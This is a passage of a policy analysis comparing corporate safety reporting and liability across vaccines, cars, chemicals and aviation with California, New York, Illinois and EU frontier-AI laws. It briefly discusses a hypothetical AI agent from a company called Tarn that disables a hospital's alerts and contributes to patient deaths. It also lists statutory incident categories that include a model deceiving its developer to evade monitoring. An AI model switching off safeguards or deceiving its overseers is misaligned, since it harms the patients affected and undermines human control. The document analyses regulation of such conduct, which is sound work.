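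Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary in 2025, has attacked the scheme more broadly. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves* quotes his statement that it "routinely dismisses meritorious cases outright or drags them out for years". He also called the scheme corrupt, but KFF notes that he offered no evidence for this. His administration also wants to extend the three-year limit for filing a claim, because some people discover an injury later. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert, worries that Kennedy will make unfounded lawsuits easier and drive manufacturers out of the business, according to Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025).

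The current law serves people injured by COVID-19 vaccines badly. A bill dated July 2026 from Representative Doggett's office (2026) would let them use the main scheme. Earlier versions, which would also have raised the caps and added special masters, failed to advance in Congress.

In October 2026 the health department also opened a clinic to study people who report illness after vaccination, and proposed paying doctors for reports to VAERS, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Payment might lead busy doctors to report genuine cases they would otherwise leave out. But Dorit Reiss, a law professor, warned that it could give unscrupulous doctors a reason to file bad reports. The number of reports would then rise even if vaccines were no more dangerous, and VAERS cannot by itself show whether a vaccine caused an illness.

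The dispute over the table matters most for the scheme's survival. Lawyers who represent petitioners want Kennedy to add a long list of injuries, and KFF reports that his allies have proposed as many as 300. A group of scholars say in George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) that the evidence falls far short of justifying such a change. At the average payment so far, about $394,000, the trust fund could cover roughly 11,800 more claims. Adding a common condition such as autism, which the special masters rejected as a vaccine injury after a long inquiry, could exhaust the fund.

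Kennedy must consult an expert commission and the public before changing the table. However, *Members removed from federal vaccine injury advisory group* (2026) cites press reports that two of the commission's members lost their seats in January 2026, before their terms ended.

The secretary might also try to remove vaccines from the scheme's table of covered vaccines. In January 2026 the government stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, and a federal court suspended that decision in March. If the government won its appeal, it could argue that some of the six no longer belonged in the scheme, although the Congressional Research Service doubts that the law clearly lets the secretary remove them. People injured by a removed vaccine would have to sue its manufacturer, which might still owe the tax on it because only Congress can repeal that tax. Renée Gentry, who runs a vaccine-injury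 law clinic, accepts that some lawyers would welcome this, but warned in Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* that it could greatly harm injured people.

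## Do other industries show the same failures?

Congress has barred most lawsuits over approved medical devices and vaccines, but has left people mostly free to sue over cars, chemicals and aircraft. Companies in the latter three industries face both reporting duties and liability. Their failures can therefore show how a company came to withhold what it knew, and whether a regulator, a court or someone else found out, but not what happens when liability is removed. The relevant facts in each case are what the company had to report, what it knew, what the regulator received and how the truth came out.

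### Early warnings about cars

In 2000, after defective Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles had killed scores of people, Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Under its rules, car makers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a quarterly list of written claims and notices attributing a death or injury to a possible defect. They must also report the number of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, and send copies of some technical reports. Under a separate rule, a manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five days of learning of it.

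Manufacturers' quarterly reports gave poor early warning of defects, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). A car can have more than 15,000 components, and manufacturers had to report problems with them under 24 broad codes. When a manufacturer asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts declined to advise. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check whether the reports were complete, but never had. The head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

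### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sent NHTSA thousands of reports about cars with a deadly defect, but NHTSA did not recognise the defect. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee knocked the keys, the engine could cut out, and the power steering and airbags would stop working.

GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch fell short of the company's own specification, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. When drivers complained of stalling in 2004 and 2005, GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas (2014), a lawyer GM had hired to investigate, gives a partial explanation in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM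 Recalls*. He found that the engineers did not understand that turning the switch also disabled the airbags, so they treated the stalls as an inconvenience and argued about cost. By the spring of 2012, though, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew about the airbags and several deaths, but GM did not tell NHTSA until about 20 months later.

Between 2003 and 2013, NHTSA received about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM on the cars it later recalled. Some of what GM sent described the fault almost exactly, but under codes that made it hard to find:

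| Date | What the document described | Code GM chose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A bulletin to dealers warned that drivers could turn the key by accident and lose electrical power | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee switched off a Pontiac Solstice several times | Electrical |
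| 2007 | A state trooper suspected that the ignition switch had stopped the airbags in a fatal Cobalt crash | None of the listed systems |

Apart from the problem with the codes, NHTSA did not follow up on evidence it already had. Two of its employees reviewed the file containing the trooper's report in 2007, and neither recorded the information about the switch. That November, the agency considered investigating why airbags in these cars had failed to open, but decided against it and did not record its reasons. The employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. Even if GM had been more honest, it would have been reporting to an office where one person spent half of each day screening about 330 consumer complaints.

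A lawsuit exposed GM's ignition switch defect. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a 2005 Cobalt in Georgia, and her parents sued. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) credits Mark Hood, an engineer working on the case, with helping to trace the crash to the switch. In 2013 an expert for the plaintiffs compared switches from different model years and found that they did not match. A GM engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, and had then told GM's investigators that he had changed nothing. The investigators had spent years wondering why newer Cobalts did better in crashes, and they learned the reason from the plaintiffs.

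Liability did much less to make GM act quickly. Valukas reports that the company's outside lawyers warned in 2011 that it might owe punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The investigation still languished, and GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt even after the expert in the lawsuit discovered the missing fact.

People still disagree about how much of this was deliberate. Valukas found incompetence and neglect, while the Meltons' lawyers told reporters that documents obtained in discovery showed a cover-up, according to the ABA Journal. The concealment that prosecutors charged GM with began only in the spring of 2012. GM paid $900 million to the government and, according to the Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*, agreed to spend another $575 million to settle most of the civil suits. By June 2015 its compensation fund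 had accepted 114 claims for deaths.

### The claims Honda did not count

Honda (2014) disclosed that from July 2003 to June 2014 it told NHTSA about 1,144 death and injury claims and left out 1,729, or 60% of the total.

*Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014), which Honda commissioned from Klein's law firm, explains how the omissions occurred. Manufacturers did not have to list individual claims made only by telephone, so Honda's software skipped any file that lacked a date of receipt for a written claim. The assistants who filled in the files did not know this and often left the date blank. The software also skipped claims filed under general headings such as "brakes", because only the narrower headings had a matching federal code.

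Klein saw no sign of deliberate concealment. The same mistakes affected files on pressure washers and rototillers, which Honda had no duty to report to NHTSA, and the missing car claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales. That is good evidence that Honda was not hiding one particular defect, even allowing for who paid for the audit.

But judging by the audit's figures, clerical error was probably the smaller part of the problem. Only 431 of the missing claims were reportable under the rule as Honda had always read it. The other 1,298 were reportable only under the broader reading of Klein's reviewers, who counted documents Honda had itself obtained, such as police reports, as notices it had "received". So three-quarters of the missing claims would probably have gone unreported even if every assistant had filled in every box. Honda conceded in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that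 its reading was wrong, and paid $70 million.

NHTSA's staff could have stopped Honda's underreporting much earlier. In late 2011 or early 2012, two of them compared Honda's quarterly reports with a list of injuries that the company had supplied separately during a recall of Takata airbags. About half a dozen incidents on the list were missing from the reports, so they called Honda to ask why. Honda explained two, promised to look into the rest and never gave a full answer. NHTSA took no action until Honda came forward in October 2014, when Takata's exploding airbags were already a national scandal. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a worse case, in which NHTSA discovered in 2004 that a recreational vehicle maker was not filing required reports and did nothing for almost ten years.

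Honda's omissions may have done little harm. Eight of the claims it failed to report involved ruptured Takata airbags, but Honda says NHTSA already knew about all eight from other sources. It is unclear whether the same is true of the 166 claims of airbags failing to open that Klein found in the first phase of his review.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Companies testing such cars must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and send a fuller report after ten days. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

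Cruise filed both reports, but neither described the dragging. NHTSA found that Cruise first described it on 3 November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had learned of the dragging from another government agency and had suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver on 24 October. Cruise said it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. It later agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

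An official who checked only whether the reports had arrived would have found nothing wrong. The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size: $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. Losing the permits did far more damage. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's leaders left and about a quarter of its workers lost their jobs. In the earlier calculation of when a company will report on itself, California supplied a penalty for silence that the reporting rule lacked. It could do so only because Cruise needed the state's permission to drive.

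Cruise held the most detailed record of the crash, as an AI developer would of its own system's failure. But people outside the company also witnessed the aftermath, because the crash happened on a city street and firefighters had to free the victim from under the car. Few failures of a chatbot or a software agent will have such outside witnesses.

### DuPont and PFOA

For decades DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment.

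DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her baby. Later in the decade it found the chemical in local drinking water, and by 1991 it had measured levels there above its own safety guideline. The EPA later alleged that DuPont had broken the law by reporting neither the baby's exposure nor the contaminated water.

Discovery in a private lawsuit gave the EPA information about PFOA that DuPont had withheld for up to 20 years. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, learned the chemical's name from a letter in which DuPont had mentioned it to the EPA. He asked the court to make DuPont hand over everything it had on PFOA, and received more than 110,000 pages. In March 2001 he sent the EPA a long summary with the documents attached. DuPont asked a court to stop him from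 sharing his findings with the government, but the court refused.

In 2005 DuPont settled with the EPA without admitting liability, paying a $10.25 million penalty and agreeing to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The civil cases cost far more. To settle a class action by local residents, DuPont paid for water filters and a panel of independent scientists. Nearly 70,000 people supplied blood samples and medical histories, and by 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims. In 2023 those two companies and Corteva, another successor, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water systems over PFOA and related chemicals.

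The 2017 settlement was about 40 times as large as the one with the EPA, partly because the EPA was punishing DuPont for failing to report, whereas the residents were claiming for their illnesses. The class action also produced a study of 70,000 neighbours, which no reporting duty could have revealed because DuPont did not have that information.

Still, the $671 million payment came 36 years after the 1981 finding about the baby. At 7% interest, a company that foresaw the payment could have covered it by setting aside about $59 million in 1981. A manager making decisions then would probably have retired before anyone paid. It is therefore far from clear that the prospect of lawsuits made DuPont careful.

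### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report such errors. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

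Filing a report also gives the sender limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA discovers the violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, provided the mistake was unintentional and the person has had no violation in the past five years. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed therefore has a selfish reason to report it. By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

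Two other features of aviation help. Airliner crashes are impossible to hide, and an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them, so an airline cannot make its record look better by omitting the worst events. Pilots also travel on the aircraft, so they have a stronger interest in fixing a hazard than a software engineer has in fixing one at a distant customer's pharmacy. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew. In the wildlife strike data, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

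Aviation's immunity is narrower than the protection in many proposals for AI safe harbours. It protects individuals from a regulator's penalty for an honest mistake, but passengers and their families can still sue the airline after an accident. Aviation is therefore a good example of reporting working alongside liability rather than replacing it.

NASA itself warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. Better engines, cockpit warning systems and training have also made flying safer, so the reporting system does not account for the whole improvement.

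### Why this did not save the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. That arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot.

Boeing had to give the FAA the information it needed to judge whether the design was safe. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and called the result catastrophic. They found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, letting it operate at low speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far. It could activate on a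 single sensor's reading. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know MCAS had become more powerful, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people and revealed that MCAS was dangerous. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, even after it estimated in December that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. As with GM, the regulator had enough information to act sooner than it did.

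Pilots could not have used NASA's reporting system to report the software fault before the first 737 MAX crash, because they did not know the software existed. After the crash, one American captain used the system to complain that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the aircraft stayed in service.

The authorised employees were in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat whom polluting plants had chosen and paid. They had more at stake than an auditor with several clients, since Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

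Fear of lawsuits did not prevent the failure either. Boeing knew that any crash would bring bad publicity and lawsuits from bereaved families. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. If penalties on that scale do not influence design decisions made years earlier, adding more liability may not help much, whereas an FAA engineer with access to the simulator results might have prevented the failure.

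### What a collection of scandals can show

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. A manufacturer that reports a weak bolt, recalls the car and prevents a crash gets little attention. NHTSA says it has influenced the recall of nearly nine million vehicles a year, on average, since 2000. The figure is the agency's own and does not separate recalls that began with a company's report, but some must have begun that way.

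These cases show that companies can hide dangerous information for years under a reporting duty, but not how often they do. Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the successes, which these cases lack. The study of late medical-device reports had one, at least for the reports that arrived. For example, companies might promptly report 10,000 defects and conceal ten under one rule, but report 20 and conceal ten under another. If every concealment eventually came out, both rules would produce ten scandals, and a newspaper reader could not tell them apart.

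The selection can also make reporting look better than it is, because the sample omits undetected concealment. It probably makes lawsuits look better than they are too. GM and DuPont are well-known examples of legal discovery because somebody sued. If the Meltons had accepted that their daughter lost control of her car, or if Tennant had sold his farm, those failures might have gone unnoticed for years longer.

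California acted on Cruise's omission within about three weeks, while the EPA went without DuPont's findings for up to two decades. The biggest difference is that outsiders knew about the Cruise crash independently, whereas almost everything known about PFOA was in DuPont's files. Honda falls somewhere between them, because NHTSA had a second list that exposed the gaps, but it did not follow up what its own staff had noticed. A second source of information therefore helps only if somebody compares it with the company's account and can penalise the company heavily if that account is false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, and recommends "trust but verify".

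In aviation, reporting also depends on who is protected. Pilots report because they can admit an honest mistake without losing their licences, and because the body that receives the report cannot punish them. The Boeing employees who knew about the simulator test had no similar protection from their employer, and immunity for Boeing itself would not have given them any.

It also matters when the duty to report begins. NASA's system collects errors that have already occurred in flight, and Cruise's reports began with a crash. But the decisive facts about the MAX, PFOA and the ignition switch existed as test results or measurements years before the public knew of any danger. A rule limited to accidents would not have applied until people had been hurt. A duty to disclose tests would have covered these facts earlier, though DuPont had something close to such a duty and ignored it.

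Where these conditions were missing, discovery sometimes compensated. It worked in the GM and DuPont cases because it let a hostile outsider open the company's files or take its product apart. NHTSA also had the power to inspect manufacturers' reporting records but had never used it. Discovery, however, depended on victims who suspected the right company and lawyers willing to spend years on the case. A regulator that routinely inspected files would not have to wait for either.

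## What do AI safety laws require companies to report, and what do they leave out?

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have let the state's Attorney General demand unredacted copies of an AI developer's safety records without waiting for a lawsuit. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, the law California passed instead, does not include that power. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modelled on SB 53.

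### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

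SB 1047 would also have penalised harm itself. If a model caused a death or damaged property, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. Victims would not have gained a new right to sue, so even this bill relied on the Attorney General to act.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence. SB 53 addresses his concern about evidence by requiring companies to produce it, but, like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models.

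After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Since developers know the most about their own models, the state should make them disclose their risk assessments and then have others check what they say. The Assembly committee quotes the report's example of the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already used the phrase after the veto, when it urged legislators to preserve SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. The phrase fits SB 1047, with its audits and access to records, better than SB 53.

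Stein and Harris replied that California already had enough evidence of harm, including scams aimed at older people, fake nude images and discriminatory automated decisions. They compared commissioning a report to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. The comparison seems unfair to experts who recommended mandatory disclosure, which tobacco companies had resisted. Stein and Harris's complaint that the report barely considered liability is stronger, because lawsuits exposed many of the tobacco industry's internal documents.

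SB 53 itself became weaker before it passed. The Assembly committee lists these changes among those that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
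| Critical safety incidents | More kinds counted even if nobody was harmed | Only one kind counts without harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Assessments of risks from a company's internal use of models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law, SB 53. The committee's list supports this claim, although it doesn't show whether a stronger bill would have survived a second veto. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several business groups opposed it or asked for further amendments.

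### What developers must publish

As enacted, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

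A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it stops people from stealing the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

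Large developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes long before release. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

These duties take effect before anyone is hurt, but they mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Even if Tarn were a large frontier developer, it could leave its engineer's memo out of every required document, because the memo described a danger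 to a few patients at a time.

### A standard that the company writes

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own approach to each of the ten topics and then to do what it described. It does not specify how safe a model must be. If Tarn promised not to release an agent that disables alerts in more than 1% of tests, it would have to keep that promise. But the Attorney General would struggle to prove that Tarn had broken a promise only to "consider all relevant test results", so Tarn's lawyers would prefer the vaguer promise.

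Tarn could also raise the limit it promised, release the agent and explain the change afterwards, because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends letting companies design their own practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise and AI changes so quickly that the government could lock in rules that don't work. Outsiders can now compare what developers promise, and a developer that breaks its promise can be fined. The report has close ties to the law and the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert working group, helped write the report and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

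This argument is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but it does less to justify accepting promises that nobody can test. California could require each developer to set measurable limits for its models and let the developer choose those limits.

### Which incidents count

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a *critical safety incident*. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

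1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

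A company would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which also covers thefts that damage property. The company may also not have to report a cyberattack by a model if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, and say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

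It is unclear whether Tarn would have to report the two deaths in the hospital. Eleven patients are too few to count as a catastrophe, and the agent switched off the hospital's alerts, not Tarn's monitoring. The remaining ground for reporting is loss of control, which the law does not define. Tarn could argue that the contractor had control of the agent throughout and that an ordinary software error caused the deaths.

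A narrow definition of a reportable incident gives companies a clearer rule and spares the state from reading about every chatbot mistake. Those aims are reasonable, but theft of model weights is rare and serious enough to report before anyone is injured.

### Who learns about an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model created an urgent danger but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have to report the danger only if the model had also deceived the developer.

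Members of the public can report too, so a nurse could tell the state about Tarn's agent. The office must review companies' reports, but it doesn't have to review the nurse's. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to demand Tarn's logs or order a fix, but the office can pass a report to other agencies that might have those powers.

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out companies' names. Legislators said that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but not to keep a hospital from learning that the AI agent in its pharmacy had killed patients elsewhere. The report also would not help those patients' families decide whom to sue.

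Developers can also redact their published frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction where they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General might obtain that version in an investigation, but would probably need a reason to start one.

California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would save companies from reporting twice, but the federal rule need not require them to send any reports to California. New York's law avoids this problem by requiring companies to send the state a copy.

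### Protection for employees who speak up

When a company decides not to report a problem, an employee may be the only other person who can. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

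An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive that report.

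The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Tarn's engineer might not qualify, since someone who builds pharmacy software may have no formal responsibility for such incidents. The memo also did not describe a catastrophic risk. But "illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations. An engineer who believed that Tarn had broken a law could rely on the older law, but a contractor doing the same job would be in a weaker position.

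### Who can enforce SB 53

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could face the penalty, $1 million is about a day's revenue.

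Causing harm is not itself one of these violations. If the two deaths were reportable and Tarn concealed them, it could owe the state $1 million for doing so, but SB 53 would not make it pay for the deaths. The families could still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place. It therefore does not displace liability the way federal law does for approved medical devices. Other proposals, such as Illinois SB 3444, would tie protection from lawsuits to compliance.

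The legislature also declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement appears among the law's findings and creates no enforceable duty, though a victim's lawyer might quote it to a judge.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's original RAISE Act was stronger than SB 53. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that it would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*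 says that the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law and could make it easier for companies to comply in several states.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties at a tenth of the original figures. But it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they can operate frontier models in New York, and to pay for the office that oversees them. Those payments should help avoid the shortage of money and staff that weakened oversight of fish processors and car makers. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that the new office can write rules, so New York may be able to fill some gaps without passing another law.

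Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law. The EU AI Act instead applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to comply.

| | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
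|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Same as New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable incidents | California's four kinds | California's four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
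| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | No audit required | Annual independent audit from 2028 | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models, and the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
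| Private right to sue under the law | No | No | No right to damages, but other liability laws still apply |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois penalties and notes that only the Attorney General can enforce them. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, confirms that the law creates no private right of action. Incident reporting starts in both states on 1 January 2027, but Illinois does not require developers to publish a framework until 2028.

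In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain. This gives developers less reason to prolong an investigation.

The EU's definition of an incident would make the biggest difference to Tarn because it does not require 50 casualties. If Tarn's model fell under these rules, the two deaths would almost certainly be reportable. The EU's penalties also rise with a company's annual turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

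New York's amended Act expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as an attempt to soften liability for companies that report. A defendant can usually make that argument anyway, so the provision probably changes little in court, though it may reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

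### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is the first state to require the independent audits that California dropped, which Cooley (2026) calls a significant change from self-reported compliance. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

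However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, including the requirement to follow the framework that the company wrote. If Tarn had promised only to consider its test results, an honest auditor could find that it had done so and was in compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. That assessment might reveal that managers routinely overruled safety staff, but SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

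Illinois bans developers from paying auditors for a favourable result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor every year. The state has adopted none of the changes that led auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly, such as assigning auditors at random. A developer can also forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but would make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

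### The White House accord

Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The administration wants to remove rules it considers burdensome so that the United States can stay ahead of China (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

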